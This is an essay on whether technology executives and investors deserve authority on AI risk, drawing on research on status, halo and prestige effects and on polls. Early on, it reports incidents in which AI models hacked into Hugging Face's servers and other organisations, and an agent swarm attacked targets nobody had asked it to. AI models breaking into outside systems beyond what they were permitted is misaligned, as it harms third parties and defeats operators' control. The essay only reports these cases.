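# Technology executives and investors as authorities on AI risk

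## Who the speakers are and what they claim to know

Founders and chief executives of technology companies, and their investors, are among the people the public hears from most often about the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI). They discuss whether AI could cause a catastrophe, meaning mass death, a permanent loss of human control or human extinction. They also discuss how governments should regulate AI and what it will do for science. A few of them trained as scientists, but most did not. They disagree sharply, so anyone who wants to defer to them first has to decide which of them to believe on each subject.

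### The dispute of September 2026

These speakers expressed most of their range of opinion within about two weeks in September 2026. They had recent break-ins by AI models to debate. In July OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, disclosed that its models had hacked into the servers of another AI company, Hugging Face. Days later its rival Anthropic, which makes Claude, reported that three of its own models had broken into three outside organisations during testing. By 6 September Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had written that no lab had solved monitoring and alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the aims that people intend) well enough to go on "scaling at maximum speed for much longer". Sloan (2026) reproduced the passage in *Pacing consensus*. In a passage that Willison (2026) quoted a day later, Pachocki also said that the strongest reason to keep training smarter models quickly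 was the need to build defences against other AI.

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that the people building AI sincerely believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Huamani (2026) reported in *‘Gambling with our lives’* that the posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, and Forlini (2026) reported over 150 million views by the afternoon of 10 September. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Coxon left two months before his equity would have vested.

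Other researchers answered him in public, and Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) collected their replies. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10 percent. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI declined to give a probability of literal extinction but called the pace of development frightening. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said on the BBC that 10 percent was a reasonable estimate of the chance of extinction.

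Jensen Huang took the other side. He runs Nvidia, which sells most of the chips used to run advanced AI. He had already mocked fellow chief executives in May for their apocalyptic warnings (Ma, 2026, *Jensen Huang says some CEOs have a 'God complex'*), and in July he had told Axios (2026) that talk of the end of humanity was "complete nonsense". In the week Coxon resigned, he added that the fears helped to drum up cybersecurity business (Axios, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang*).

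The heads of the two companies that Coxon had accused moved the opposite way. Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, told his staff that the firm was open to slowing down, perhaps together with other labs, according to a Bloomberg report cited on 11 September in The News International's *Why Sam Altman is suddenly talking about slowing down AI?* (2026). The next day Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), an essay calling on the industry to slow the rate at which it makes models more capable. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors and that, in the Hugging Face incident, a swarm of AI agents had attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack. He worried that within six to twelve months such a swarm could take over the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

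Amodei's plan had three steps. Each frontier developer (a company that trains the most capable general models) would give outside evaluators the same access as an employee, which Anthropic promised to do immediately. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common standards and on limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Amodei added that pacing progress did not mean halting it.

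Altman promised the same day to match the commitment on evaluators (Constantin, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, 2026). That weekend he wrote on X that development should be "slower than it otherwise could be", which ABC7's *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026) quoted alongside Amodei's words. He granted that the shift towards safety would mean giving something up but thought it worthwhile (Deccan Chronicle, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development*, 2026). Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX also builds AI, responded favourably to the essay too.

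Huang made his best-known remark about a week later, when he told CBS in an interview that there was "a 0% chance" that 2030 would be the end of the world. He also argued that concern about safety was legitimate, that the public warnings had no grounding in science, that safety was mainly an engineering problem, and that existing law should come before new law, according to Hong (2026), in *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’*. *Enough predictions* (Scribner, 2026) reported that he called predictions of doom "hurtful" at a software conference in San Francisco on 23 September. The same day, Altman and Amodei urged world leaders to cooperate on governing AI, according to Compton and Lachter (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs warn AI could threaten humanity without safeguards*.

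Neither camp had changed its position by the end of autumn. On 30 November Altman called for limits on how far machine intelligence may get ahead of human intelligence, and Amodei proposed what *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) described as a "speed limit" on development.

These claims differed in subject and time frame. Coxon was reporting what people inside the labs believe. Amodei's dated forecast was about a crippled internet, not extinction. Huang's zero applied to 2030, Hubinger's 10 percent applied to a decade, and Hinton gave no deadline. Huang's and Hubinger's figures are compatible if all of the danger comes after 2030.

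### How executives entered the debate

The mathematician Alan Turing predicted in 1951 that machines would eventually take control, and Norbert Wiener, also a mathematician, gave a similar warning within the decade. Technology executives began giving such warnings some sixty years later. The most prominent of the early ones was Musk, who was then running a car company and a rocket company. In August 2014, after reading *Superintelligence* by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, he wrote on Twitter that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. That October he told an audience at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that AI was probably humanity's biggest existential threat, and compared building it to "summoning the demon".

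Altman followed in February 2015, when he was president of Y Combinator, a firm that funds start-ups. He wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. He and Musk founded OpenAI with several others that December. Amodei says he began working on AI's risks in 2016, five years before Anthropic existed. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) emphasizes this order of events because it bears on the leaders' motives.

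In March 2023 Musk signed an open letter asking for a six-month pause in the training of the largest models. (Amodei's view in 2026 is that slowing down made little sense in 2023, because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much about alignment from them.) Two months later the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that called the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signers included Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, another founder of modern machine learning, as well as Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. TechRadar still describes the statement as the joint work of scientists and industry leaders, which is how most readers first encountered it. The statement gave no argument, date or probability. It showed that company heads and eminent scientists agreed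 on a priority, but not whether they had the same reasons.

Elon Musk has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 20 percent. Jensen Huang declined to give a direct answer when an interviewer asked him about that figure, according to TechSpot.

### Four kinds of speaker

Headlines tend to call all these people "tech leaders" or "AI leaders", which hides large differences in what they have studied.

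Some speakers are company leaders who trained or published as researchers in a relevant field. Amodei studied physics at Stanford and earned a doctorate in biophysics at Princeton, where he worked on the electrical activity of neural circuits, according to the profile *Dario Amodei*. He then did AI research at Baidu, Google and OpenAI. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he says that he began as a biologist and moved to AI in 2014 because he expected it to speed up medicine. Hassabis holds a doctorate in cognitive neuroscience and shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for an AI system that predicts protein shapes.

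Huang is one of the engineers turned managers. He has degrees in electrical engineering from Oregon State University and Stanford, and he designed chips for other firms before he co-founded Nvidia in 1993. He has detailed knowledge of the hardware that large models run on. How a trained model behaves is a different subject, though the two are close enough that an audience may not notice the shift from one to the other.

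Altman and Musk are founders without research training. Altman left Stanford after two years of computer science to start a company that let phone users share their location. Musk has bachelor's degrees in physics and economics from the University of Pennsylvania and left a doctoral programme almost immediately after enrolling. Both have spent years around leading researchers and have presumably learned a lot from them, but by listening and asking questions, as a well-placed journalist might.

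Venture capitalists, who buy stakes in many young companies and expect a few successes to pay for the failures, also speak about AI risk. Marc Andreessen studied computer science at the University of Illinois and helped write Mosaic, an early web browser, before he turned to investing. His 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World* called the idea that AI would decide to kill humanity a category error. Jaan Tallinn, who has a degree in theoretical physics and was one of the engineers who built Skype, led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. He has warned for more than a decade that AI could cause human extinction.

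As that last pair suggests, speakers of the same type can disagree about AI risk. The executive-scientists are also divided. Yann LeCun, who shared computing's Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio and has since founded a company, thinks the fears are badly mistaken. Coxon and Hubinger fall outside all four groups because they are researchers who don't run companies.

### Three kinds of question

Executives rarely keep to one subject. In his September essay, Amodei first says he believes AI could cure most major diseases in five to ten years, then discusses the danger of a hijacked internet, and finally proposes industry rules. These claims about science, catastrophe and regulation require different kinds of expertise.

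To judge the chance of a catastrophe, a person needs to know enough machine learning to understand how training shapes a model's behaviour and how often the safeguards fail. They also need to know the other field each kind of disaster involves, such as computer security for a swarm that seizes the internet or virology for an engineered plague. Finally, they need skill in forecasting events that have never happened, which none of these fields teaches. In a report carried by ABC7, the Associated Press wrote that "no one knows" how reasonable the fears are.

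Regulation requires law, economics and some knowledge of how public agencies work in practice. Amodei supports his plan for embedded evaluators with a precedent from banking, where supervisors sometimes work inside the banks they oversee. Judging whether this arrangement has made banks safer takes expertise in bank supervision, which years of training language models do not provide. Some questions about regulation cannot be settled by expertise of any kind. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks who ought to set the speed of AI development and whether the industry should police itself. An engineer can say what a slower pace would involve, but an engineer's view on how much risk a society should run, and who gets to decide, carries no more authority than anyone else's.

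Predicting what AI will do for a science requires knowledge of that science as well as of AI. A forecast about curing diseases depends partly on how fast models will improve, a subject on which a frontier developer's chief executive is well informed. It also depends on how long it takes to recruit patients, follow them for years and satisfy a regulator. Amodei's doctorate helps more with the biology than with the clinical trials.

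### Authority and trespass

Philosophers call a person an epistemic authority on a subject when others have good reason to believe what that person says about it. A person has perceived authority when others treat them as an epistemic authority, whether or not they deserve it. An obscure specialist may be an epistemic authority without being treated as one.

In *Epistemic Trespassing* (2019), Nathan Ballantyne examined a common problem he calls trespassing, in which people who are competent in one field pass judgment on a question in another, where they lack the relevant evidence, skills, or both. Linus Pauling, a standard example, won a Nobel Prize for chemistry and later made claims for vitamin C that medical research did not support. Ballantyne paid special attention to hybrid questions, which require evidence and skills from several fields. Trespassing on these questions is hard to avoid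 and hard to notice because the speaker does know part of the answer.

Ballantyne also considered what a trespasser might say in defence. The other field may have nothing relevant to offer, nothing in it could reasonably change the speaker's mind, or the speaker's own skills may carry over. Each of these can be true, but knowing whether it is usually takes some knowledge of the other field, which the trespasser has little of. Ballantyne advises greater modesty and more work with people in that field.

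AI catastrophe is a hybrid question, one that spans several fields, so nearly everyone who speaks about it goes beyond their own expertise at some point. Huang does when he moves from chips to the behaviour of future models, and Amodei does when he moves from models to the economic damage of a botnet. Pointing this out is therefore not enough to settle the argument, but it helps a listener separate the parts of a statement that rest on the speaker's own competence from the parts that need support from someone else.

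The listener still has to choose between people who know more than he or she does. Alvin Goldman took up this predicament in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001). A novice faces two experts who disagree and cannot check their claims directly. Goldman listed five kinds of evidence that the novice can use all the same:

1. the arguments that each expert gives, both for his or her own view and against the rival's;
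2. agreement from other experts with one side or the other;
3. appraisals of the experts by people qualified to appraise them, including degrees, prizes and appointments;
4. signs of interests or biases that bear on the question;
5. the experts' past records of being right.

Goldman acknowledged that all five have limits. A novice who cannot follow an argument's technical premises can still notice that one expert has answered every objection and the other has not, but this may show only who debates better. Agreement adds little evidence when the people who agree would have done so regardless, as a guru's disciples would. The Anthropic employees who backed Coxon presumably formed their opinions partly by talking to one another, so agreement among three of them is weaker evidence than agreement among three strangers would be.

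Goldman thought that track records might be a novice's best evidence, because anyone can eventually check some claims that only specialists can assess when they are made. Few people understand how astronomers predict an eclipse, but anyone can see whether it happens. Huang's statement about 2030 will become checkable when that year ends. An uneventful 2030 would prove him right about the date, but it would be little evidence against Hubinger, who considers survival more likely than not and whose estimate covers a period extending well beyond 2030.

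## Why business success is taken for wider expertise, and by whom

Few people can follow the technical arguments about how future AI models will behave, but anyone can see that Nvidia has made Huang enormously rich. A listener without better evidence may conclude that Huang must be exceptionally able to have built such a company, and that he is therefore probably right about AI. Psychologists and sociologists have studied both steps of this reasoning, mostly with people and tasks unrelated to AI.

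### From wealth to ability

People judging a group of strangers want to know what the strangers intend and how capable they are of doing it. In *A Model of (Often Mixed) Stereotype Content* (2002), Fiske, Cuddy and colleagues built a theory of stereotypes on these two judgments, which they called warmth and competence. They predicted that people would infer a group's competence from its status, and that groups competing with everyone else for power and resources would seem cold.

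They tested this on 73 students at the University of Massachusetts and 38 other adults, most of them friends or relatives of students. Each person rated 23 groups, including rich people, housewives, blue-collar workers and welfare recipients, on scales from 1 to 5. The competence scale measured how competent, intelligent, confident, independent and competitive people thought a group's members were, and the status scale measured how they rated the prestige of the members' jobs, their economic success and their education.

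Across the 23 groups, average status and average competence correlated at 0.98 among the students and 0.97 among the other adults, where 1 is a perfect match. Averaging over many raters reduces the effect of individual differences, which raises such correlations. When the researchers calculated the correlation for each rater separately, it averaged 0.83 among the students and 0.64 among the other adults, which is still high. Status had almost no relation to warmth. Rich people were rated more competent than warm by the widest margin of any group, about 1.7 points among the students and 1.5 among the other adults.

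The researchers denied that they had measured the same thing twice, since a good job, money and education are not conceptually identical to ability. That is surely right, and the result matters here because the raters nonetheless treated them as very nearly identical. Still, a person might fairly expect the rich to have some of the traits on the competence scale. Confidence and competitiveness probably do help people make money, but neither makes anyone a better judge of AI.

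Fiske and her co-authors suggested that people attribute someone's position to personal traits and overlook circumstances, or that they like to believe people get what they deserve. They also considered the opposite possibility, that resentful observers attribute other people's wealth to inheritance, luck or cheating, but the ratings showed little sign of this. Resentment of the rich showed up in low scores for warmth but did not lower their scores for ability.

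However, the participants were told to report how American society views each group and to leave out their own beliefs. The study therefore measured which stereotypes people recognise, and people can recognise a stereotype without believing it. *Poor but Warm, Rich but Cold (and Competent)*, by Durante, Tablante and Fiske, later examined personal beliefs as well as national stereotypes, and in its international data the rich were again seen as competent but cold. Neither study covered the founders of technology companies, and listeners who know something about Musk or Altman may not apply the stereotype to them.

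### How one impression colours the rest

The halo effect is the tendency for one good impression of a person to raise our judgment of their unrelated qualities. The psychologist Edward Thorndike named it in 1920, after he noticed that army officers who rated a man highly for physique tended to rate him highly for intelligence and character too. Ratings like these could also be correlated because good qualities really do go together.

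In *The Halo Effect*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) avoided this problem by keeping the person the same and changing the impression he gave. They filmed two interviews of about seven minutes with one psychology instructor, a Belgian who spoke English with a marked accent. He was enthusiastic and respectful towards his students in one interview, but cold and rigid in the other, where he said he set weekly quizzes because he couldn't trust students to do the reading. Each of 118 University of Michigan students watched one of the two interviews.

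The students rated how much they liked the instructor on an eight-point scale, giving the warm version 5.48 and the cold version 3.18. Most of those who saw the warm version found his appearance and mannerisms appealing, while most of those who saw the cold version found them irritating. About half of the first group liked his accent, but the overwhelming majority of the second did not. Another 34 students watched the films with the sound off and rated his appearance and mannerisms almost identically in both, so the difference must have come from what he said.

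Hardly any of the students realised that liking or disliking the man had affected their other ratings, and most of those asked said it had not. Those who had seen the cold version tended to believe that his looks and accent had made them dislike him, when in fact their dislike had lowered their ratings of his looks and accent. If listeners can't detect a halo in their own judgment of an accent, they seem unlikely to detect one in their judgment of an argument.

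A 1974 experiment by David Landy and Harold Sigall, which Nisbett and Wilson describe, tested something closer to how people judge arguments. Male students read an essay and gave it a higher mark if they thought an attractive woman had written it. The effect was very strong, especially when the essay was rather poor.

Neither experiment involved success or money, but Barry Staw's *Attribution of the "Causes" of Performance* (1975) did. Staw had small groups of students forecast a company's sales and earnings from its financial records, then told randomly chosen groups that they had done well and the others that they had done badly. The groups that heard good news described themselves as more cohesive, more motivated and better at communicating than the groups that heard bad news. A business article about the habits of successful teams could have been convincing if it were based on these descriptions,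 but it would have been worthless because the groups' success was assigned at random.

### From ability to being right about something else

Experiments on status suggest that people often fail to distinguish between brilliance and expertise in a particular subject. Someone who made the distinction might think that Huang is brilliant and still see no reason to ask his opinion of vaccines.

In *Status and Influence in Small Group Interactions* (1968), James Moore asked junior college students to judge which of two black-and-white patterns contained more white. Each student gave an answer, saw what was supposedly a partner's answer, and then made a final choice. Moore had rigged the partner's answers so that they usually disagreed with the student's. Students who believed the partner attended Stanford changed their answers more often than students who believed the partner was in high school,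 even though admission to Stanford is poor evidence of skill at judging patterns.

Business owners had a similar advantage in the mock juries that Fred Strodtbeck, Rita James and Charles Hawkins described in *Social Status in Jury Deliberations* (1957). People drawn from real jury pools listened to a recorded trial and reached a verdict. They chose proprietors as foremen far more often than the proprietors' share of the group would predict. Proprietors also talked more than labourers, and the other jurors found them more helpful. Running a business may teach a person to chair a meeting, which would justify some of this, but it is less clear why it should help anyone weigh evidence about an accident.

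Joseph Berger and other sociologists explain such results as a misplaced burden of proof. People carry a person's standing over to a new task by default, and stop only when something shows them that it doesn't apply. On this account, an audience can defer to a chip executive about extinction risk without believing that selling chips teaches anyone about it, simply because nobody has pointed out the gap.

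Listeners can misjudge who is competent even after seeing good evidence. For *Epistemic spillovers* (2019), Marks, Copland and colleagues recruited Americans online for a two-part task. In the first part, participants sorted coloured shapes into "blaps" and "not blaps" and answered political questions in between. After each answer they saw the response of one of four sources, presented as other people but simulated by the researchers. Two sources agreed with the participant on 80 percent of the political questions and two on only 20 percent. Within each pair, one source was right about 80 percent of the shapes and the other about half, no better than chance. After every shape, participants learned whether the source had been right.

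They then rated the four sources, and in the second part they sorted 120 more shapes, each time choosing between two sources for advice. The researchers had told them their bonus depended on how well they did, so they had reason to pick the source that was good at shapes. The researchers ran the experiment twice, with 97 and 101 people.

| Source | Rated competence at shapes, out of 100 (experiments 1 and 2) | Share of all choices (experiments 1 and 2) |
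|---|---|---|
| Politically similar, 80% accurate | 75 and 72 | 33% and 33% |
| Politically similar, 50% accurate | 69 and 67 | 30% and 27% |
| Politically different, 80% accurate | 63 and 62 | 24% and 23% |
| Politically different, 50% accurate | 56 and 58 | 13% and 18% |

Participants gave some weight to accuracy, but in both experiments they thought the like-minded coin-tosser was better at shapes than the skilled source with different politics. In the first experiment they also went to the coin-tosser for advice more often, by a margin that chance would rarely produce. In the second the difference pointed the same way but could easily have been chance. After taking advice, participants were also more willing to change their answers if the source shared their politics. Marks and colleagues traced much of the preference to the mistaken ratings of competence, so people thought they were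 consulting the better expert and were not simply seeking agreeable company.

The result has limits. The researchers admitted people to the second part only if they could correctly say which sources resembled them, which excluded 57 of 154 in the first experiment and 85 of 186 in the second. They also varied political agreement but not wealth or fame, so the study is a better guide to why audiences split over the same executive than to the effect of wealth or fame. Musk's campaigning for Donald Trump in 2024 has no bearing on what he knows, but it has probably made some Americans readier to believe him about AI and others less ready.

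### Copying the people whom others admire

A listener can also go by what everybody else is doing instead of inferring ability from wealth. Joseph Henrich and Francisco Gil-White explained why this would be tempting in *The evolution of prestige* (2001), a theoretical paper with no new experiments. Some high-ranking people get their position by force or threat. Others have prestige, which their admirers give freely because they hope to learn from them. On this theory, natural selection favoured people who could spot the most successful members of a group and copy them. It also favoured flattery and deference, which help a learner spend more time with a successful person.

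The theory implies that people will tend to learn from famous businesspeople even on matters unrelated to business. A novice who watches a good hunter can't easily tell whether the hunter succeeds because of his arrows, his route or what he eats for breakfast. Copying all of it is easy, so learners pick up much that is irrelevant. A newcomer who has never seen anyone hunt can save effort by learning from whoever the others crowd around. Psychologists use the term prestige bias for the resulting tendency to learn from people whom others already admire, including on matters unrelated to their success.

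It is uncertain how far prestige in one field extends to unrelated matters. In *Prestige-Biased Cultural Learning* (2012), Maciej Chudek and colleagues showed children aged three and four a film in which bystanders watched one adult for ten seconds and ignored another. The children's odds of then copying the adult who had drawn attention were more than twice their odds of copying the other. But when the bystanders had watched someone use tools, the children followed her choice of tools and not her choice of food, and the reverse was true when the bystanders had watched her choose food.

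If small children treat tools and food as separate domains, adults can presumably tell a chip designer from a doctor. But the boundaries within AI are hard for outsiders to see. To them, designing processors, managing a laboratory, training a model and predicting what a far stronger model would do are all "AI", much as hammers and saws are both "tools". Even if prestige bias operated only within a domain, it would still lead people to ask Huang about human extinction from AI.

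### Celebrity chief executives

So far, it has been assumed that the public credits a company's success to a particular person. A large company's results depend on thousands of employees, competitors' mistakes, interest rates and luck, but the business press does much to present them as one person's achievement.

Mathew Hayward, Violina Rindova and Timothy Pollock argued in *Believing One's Own Press* (2004) that a chief executive becomes a celebrity when journalists spread the view that his or her actions caused the firm's good performance. Journalists have to explain complicated events briefly and hold a reader's interest, and a person with a plan makes a better story than a favourable market. They are most likely to credit the chief executive when the firm repeatedly does things that its rivals don't, because the behaviour then seems to reflect his or her personality. An odd manner or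 a colourful private life also makes this more likely, because it suggests that the unusual strategy came from an unusual mind.

James Meindl, Sanford Ehrlich and Janet Dukerich had found a similar pattern in *The Romance of Leadership* (1985). They found that *Wall Street Journal* headlines about 34 large companies emphasized leaders more when the companies were doing well. In their experiments, readers gave leaders more of the credit or blame when results were extreme.

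Nvidia's rise shows what such stories leave out. Huang had been promoting the use of graphics chips for general computing since the 2000s, and few rivals had committed themselves to anything similar. That fits the description of a distinctive and consistent strategy almost perfectly. But the chips became indispensable to AI after 2012, when Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton, who were then at the University of Toronto, used two of Nvidia's gaming cards to train a network that won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin. Huang deserves credit for having the product ready. An account in which he foresaw the whole of modern AI would credit him with other people's discovery, and would also make him sound like the right person to ask about what comes next. (How much a record like this does reveal about someone's judgment is a separate question.)

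Hayward and his co-authors focused mostly on how the publicity affects the executive. Someone who reads for years that his decisions made the company successful may come to believe it, grow overconfident about future decisions and persist with the methods that made him famous. Their paper proposed this theory but did not test it. If they are right, an executive can make the same mistake as his audience, so his confident tone is poor evidence that he has checked whether his competence extends to the subject.

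### What celebrities can do with belief

*Celebrity, Democracy, and Epistemic Power* (2020), by Alfred Archer and three other philosophers, defines epistemic power as the ability to influence what people think, believe and know, and to help or hinder others in doing the same. Celebrities have a great deal of this power because they command attention and audiences often give them more credence than their knowledge warrants.

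Attention and credence do not always go together. Hundreds of thousands of people may read an executive's post to laugh at it, and it still takes time they might have spent reading something else. A little-known specialist trusted by a small group has credence but little reach. The definition also covers power over whether other speakers are heard. When Amodei promised to let outside evaluators into Anthropic, he made those evaluators more likely to be heard. When Huang described the public warnings as lacking any grounding in science, he made people less likely to listen to Hubinger, whose work is scientific research on exactly this problem.

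Archer and his colleagues object to this on democratic grounds. Citizens are supposed to have a roughly equal chance to persuade one another, and voters can't remove a celebrity who misuses influence the way they can remove a minister. The objection doesn't depend on whether the celebrity is right, so it applies equally to Amodei's warnings and Huang's reassurances.

The comparison with celebrities fits company leaders imperfectly. An actor who campaigns on climate policy has fame but no special knowledge, whereas the head of a frontier developer knows things about unreleased models that the public would like to know. Company leaders therefore deserve some of the credence they get, and the philosophers' complaint applies only to the rest. Fame does not always come first either, since few people had heard of Coxon before his resignation posts reached a vast audience. Some of that reach came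 from the prominence of the companies he was accusing. The same posts from an employee of an obscure laboratory would hardly have spread as far.

### What the public thinks of technology leaders

If the status research applies to technology executives, people should see them as able but not well-meaning. Polls of Americans strongly support the prediction about their intentions.

Pew Research Center regularly asks how much confidence people have in various groups to act in the public's best interests. In November 2026, 33 percent of adults had confidence in technology company leaders (Ludwig 2026, *Key finding*). Only 4 percent had a great deal of confidence and 29 percent a fair amount, while 45 percent had little and 22 percent had none (*One in three Americans has confidence in tech company leaders, Pew finds*, 2026). In an earlier Pew survey that asked the same question about scientists,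 77 percent of adults had confidence in them, including 28 percent who had a great deal (Kikuchi 2026, *Americans’ confidence in scientists*).

| Group | Adults with at least a fair amount of confidence | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Scientists | 77% | Kikuchi |
| The military | 75% | *One in three Americans* |
| Police officers | 71% | *One in three Americans* |
| Religious leaders | 56% | *One in three Americans* |
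| Journalists | 52% | *One in three Americans* |
| Business leaders | 38% | *One in three Americans* |
| Technology company leaders | 33% | *One in three Americans* |
| Elected officials | 32% | *One in three Americans* |

Technology leaders and elected officials are effectively level, because the margin of error for the technology question was 2.6 points. The 44-point gap between technology leaders and scientists is far larger than that margin. The two figures come from different surveys, but confidence in scientists had moved by only one point in the previous year, so the timing can't account for much of the gap.

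Confidence in scientists differs by party, at 90 percent among Democrats and 65 percent among Republicans, but even the Republican figure is almost twice the national figure for technology leaders. Researchers at the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) also found a partisan difference in whether people trust scientists to keep the public's interests in mind, though they did not find AI itself to be a polarised issue. A harder problem for the comparison is that the word "scientist" probably makes people think of doctors and professors. It is unclear how they would classify Pachocki or Hubinger, who are scientists working for the companies in question.

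Surveys about AI in particular give similar results. The Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 5,119 adults in February 2026. The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (2026) reported that 59 percent of them distrusted companies to handle AI responsibly and even more, 67 percent, distrusted the government to regulate it. In October, Johnson (2026) wrote in *How America's AI Trust Issues Could Impact the Midterms* that most American voters did not trust the leaders of AI companies to make decisions in society's best interests. A survey in TechRadar's *Young people increasingly don't trust AI* found that young people were also suspicious of the industry's leading figures, and Gallup (2026) found that young adults had cooled especially sharply towards AI and how businesses use it.

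When pollsters ask who should be in charge of AI, the answers depend on the options offered. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, asked who should determine how advanced AI is developed. Technology companies came fourth, behind international scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientific organisations. The industry did best in a Fox News poll that asked who should oversee AI. There, 28 percent of voters chose the technology industry, ahead of state governments at 26 percent, Congress at 24 percent and the president at 11 percent. Part of that lead comes from splitting government into three options, which together drew 61 percent. Still, more than a quarter of voters were willing to let the industry oversee itself, so the public does give executives some authority.

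All of these questions concern motives or power rather than whether technology leaders understand AI, so the polls don't test the first half of the prediction. A person can think that Altman would put OpenAI ahead of the public and still think he knows what is coming. Fiske's ratings suggest that many people hold this combination of views about the rich. Someone who sees an executive this way may ignore his advice on regulation but accept his account of what the next model will be able to do.

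### Whether the public follows what executives say

Most Americans share the worry that some executives have voiced. In an October 2026 Associated Press–NORC poll, 64 percent thought AI was developing too fast (Scripps News, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, 2026). This might look like an effect of the September warnings from Altman and Amodei.

The earlier polls make that doubtful. In Pew's February survey, according to The Next Web, nearly two-thirds of Americans already said that AI was advancing too quickly. The following month, Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that a growing number of people expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives. So the share of the public that wanted a slower pace was roughly the same before and after the two best-known heads of AI companies endorsed one. The pollsters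 worded their questions differently, and Huang's dismissals may have offset some of the warnings. The comparison therefore can't rule out an effect, but it suggests that the executives adopted this view after much of the public already held it.

Carl Hovland and Walter Weiss tested what a speaker's identity adds to a message in a classic experiment, *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness* (1951). They gave students articles on four topics and changed only the name of the source. One article discussed whether it was yet practical to build a nuclear-powered submarine. Some students read that it came from the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the laboratory that designed the atomic bomb, and others that it came from the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*. Averaged over the four topics, the credible sources moved a net 23 percent of readers towards the article's position,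 and the other sources moved about 7 percent. Four weeks later the difference had disappeared. The students seemed to have remembered the content but lost track of where it came from.

The delayed result suggests that the low trust Pew found may protect people less than it appears to. Readers who discount a claim today because it comes from a technology billionaire may remember it next month only as something they read about AI. If so, the executive whom journalists quote most has an advantage even with an audience that dislikes him.

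A proper test would give randomly chosen readers the same warning, or the same reassurance, under the name of either a chief executive or a university scientist. It would ask separately how much the speaker knew and how honest the speaker was, because the stereotype of the rich predicts opposite answers to the two questions. It would also need to question the readers again a month later. None of the polls on AI used this design. Marks and his colleagues show that such a design can detect a bias that participants don't notice, but their sources differed in politics, not occupation.

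### Deference among elites

Investors, editors and officials can rely heavily on a founder's reputation, even though they have better access to experts than the public has. They did so with the blood-testing company Theranos. Its founder, Elizabeth Holmes, had left Stanford at 19 with no medical training. She raised more than $700 million from investors and assembled a board that included two former secretaries of state, Henry Kissinger and George Shultz, and the general James Mattis. Magazines put her on their covers. The technology did not work as she claimed, and in 2022 a jury convicted her of defrauding investors.

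Hardly anyone on that board could have assessed a blood test, but each new member could see that the others had joined. This is the newcomer's shortcut from the theory of prestige, applied to statesmen rather than hunters. A single case, remembered because it ended badly, can't show how common such deference is, but it does show that seniority and good connections don't prevent it. They may even make it more likely, because well-connected people have more eminent friends to copy.

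The stereotype research gives another reason to expect more deference from people in high positions. Fiske and her co-authors held that people tend to see their own group and its close allies as both competent and warm. Most of the public see technology billionaires as a distant and rather cold group, but a fund manager, newspaper proprietor or senator may know one as a neighbour, donor or former classmate. Such a listener would infer ability from success, as people usually do, but without the usual suspicion about motives. This is a prediction from the theory, and it would not hold for everyone in a high position. Politicians who see the technology companies as rivals for power should see the companies' leaders as cold, since the theory says people generally see competitors that way.

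The evidence so far suggests that the public pays attention to technology executives and probably thinks they are clever, but mostly does not trust them. Elites seem more likely to defer to executives by acting on what they say. Investors commit money on a founder's word, and officials often turn to company heads for advice on AI. Some of this apparent deference has another explanation. A senator who invites Altman to testify may have little faith in his judgment and simply want to hear from the person who decides what OpenAI builds next.

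## What business success shows about a person's judgment

Investors who back a founder on reputation assume that the earlier success came from ability and that this ability will lead to success again. Researchers in management and finance have tested both assumptions with simulations, forecasters' records and the histories of thousands of start-ups. They have found evidence of skill, but less than the size of the fortunes suggests.

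### Why the biggest winners may not be the ablest

Jerker Denrell and Chengwei Liu showed in *Top Performers Are Not the Most Impressive When Extreme Performance Indicates Unreliability* (2012) that the biggest winners are not always the best players, even though better players usually win more often. According to an account on the health site The Doctor Will See You Now, they simulated five million players of a 50-round game in which each round ended in success or failure. Players varied in skill and in how much the result of one round affected the next. Those just below the top were often more skilled than those at the very top.

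Suppose, for example, that a player's chance of winning a round is a weighted average of his skill and his last result, where a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0. A skilled player who wins 70 percent of rounds regardless of earlier results has about one chance in 55 million of winning 50 rounds in a row. A mediocre player has an even chance in the first round, but if his last result gets 95 percent of the weight, he has a 97.5 percent chance of winning again after each win. He therefore has about one chance in seven of winning all 50. A perfect record is therefore mainly evidence of high dependency on the last result. Players with perfect records are still better than average, because skill helps at every level of dependency, but a player who has lost several times and recovered has given stronger evidence of skill.

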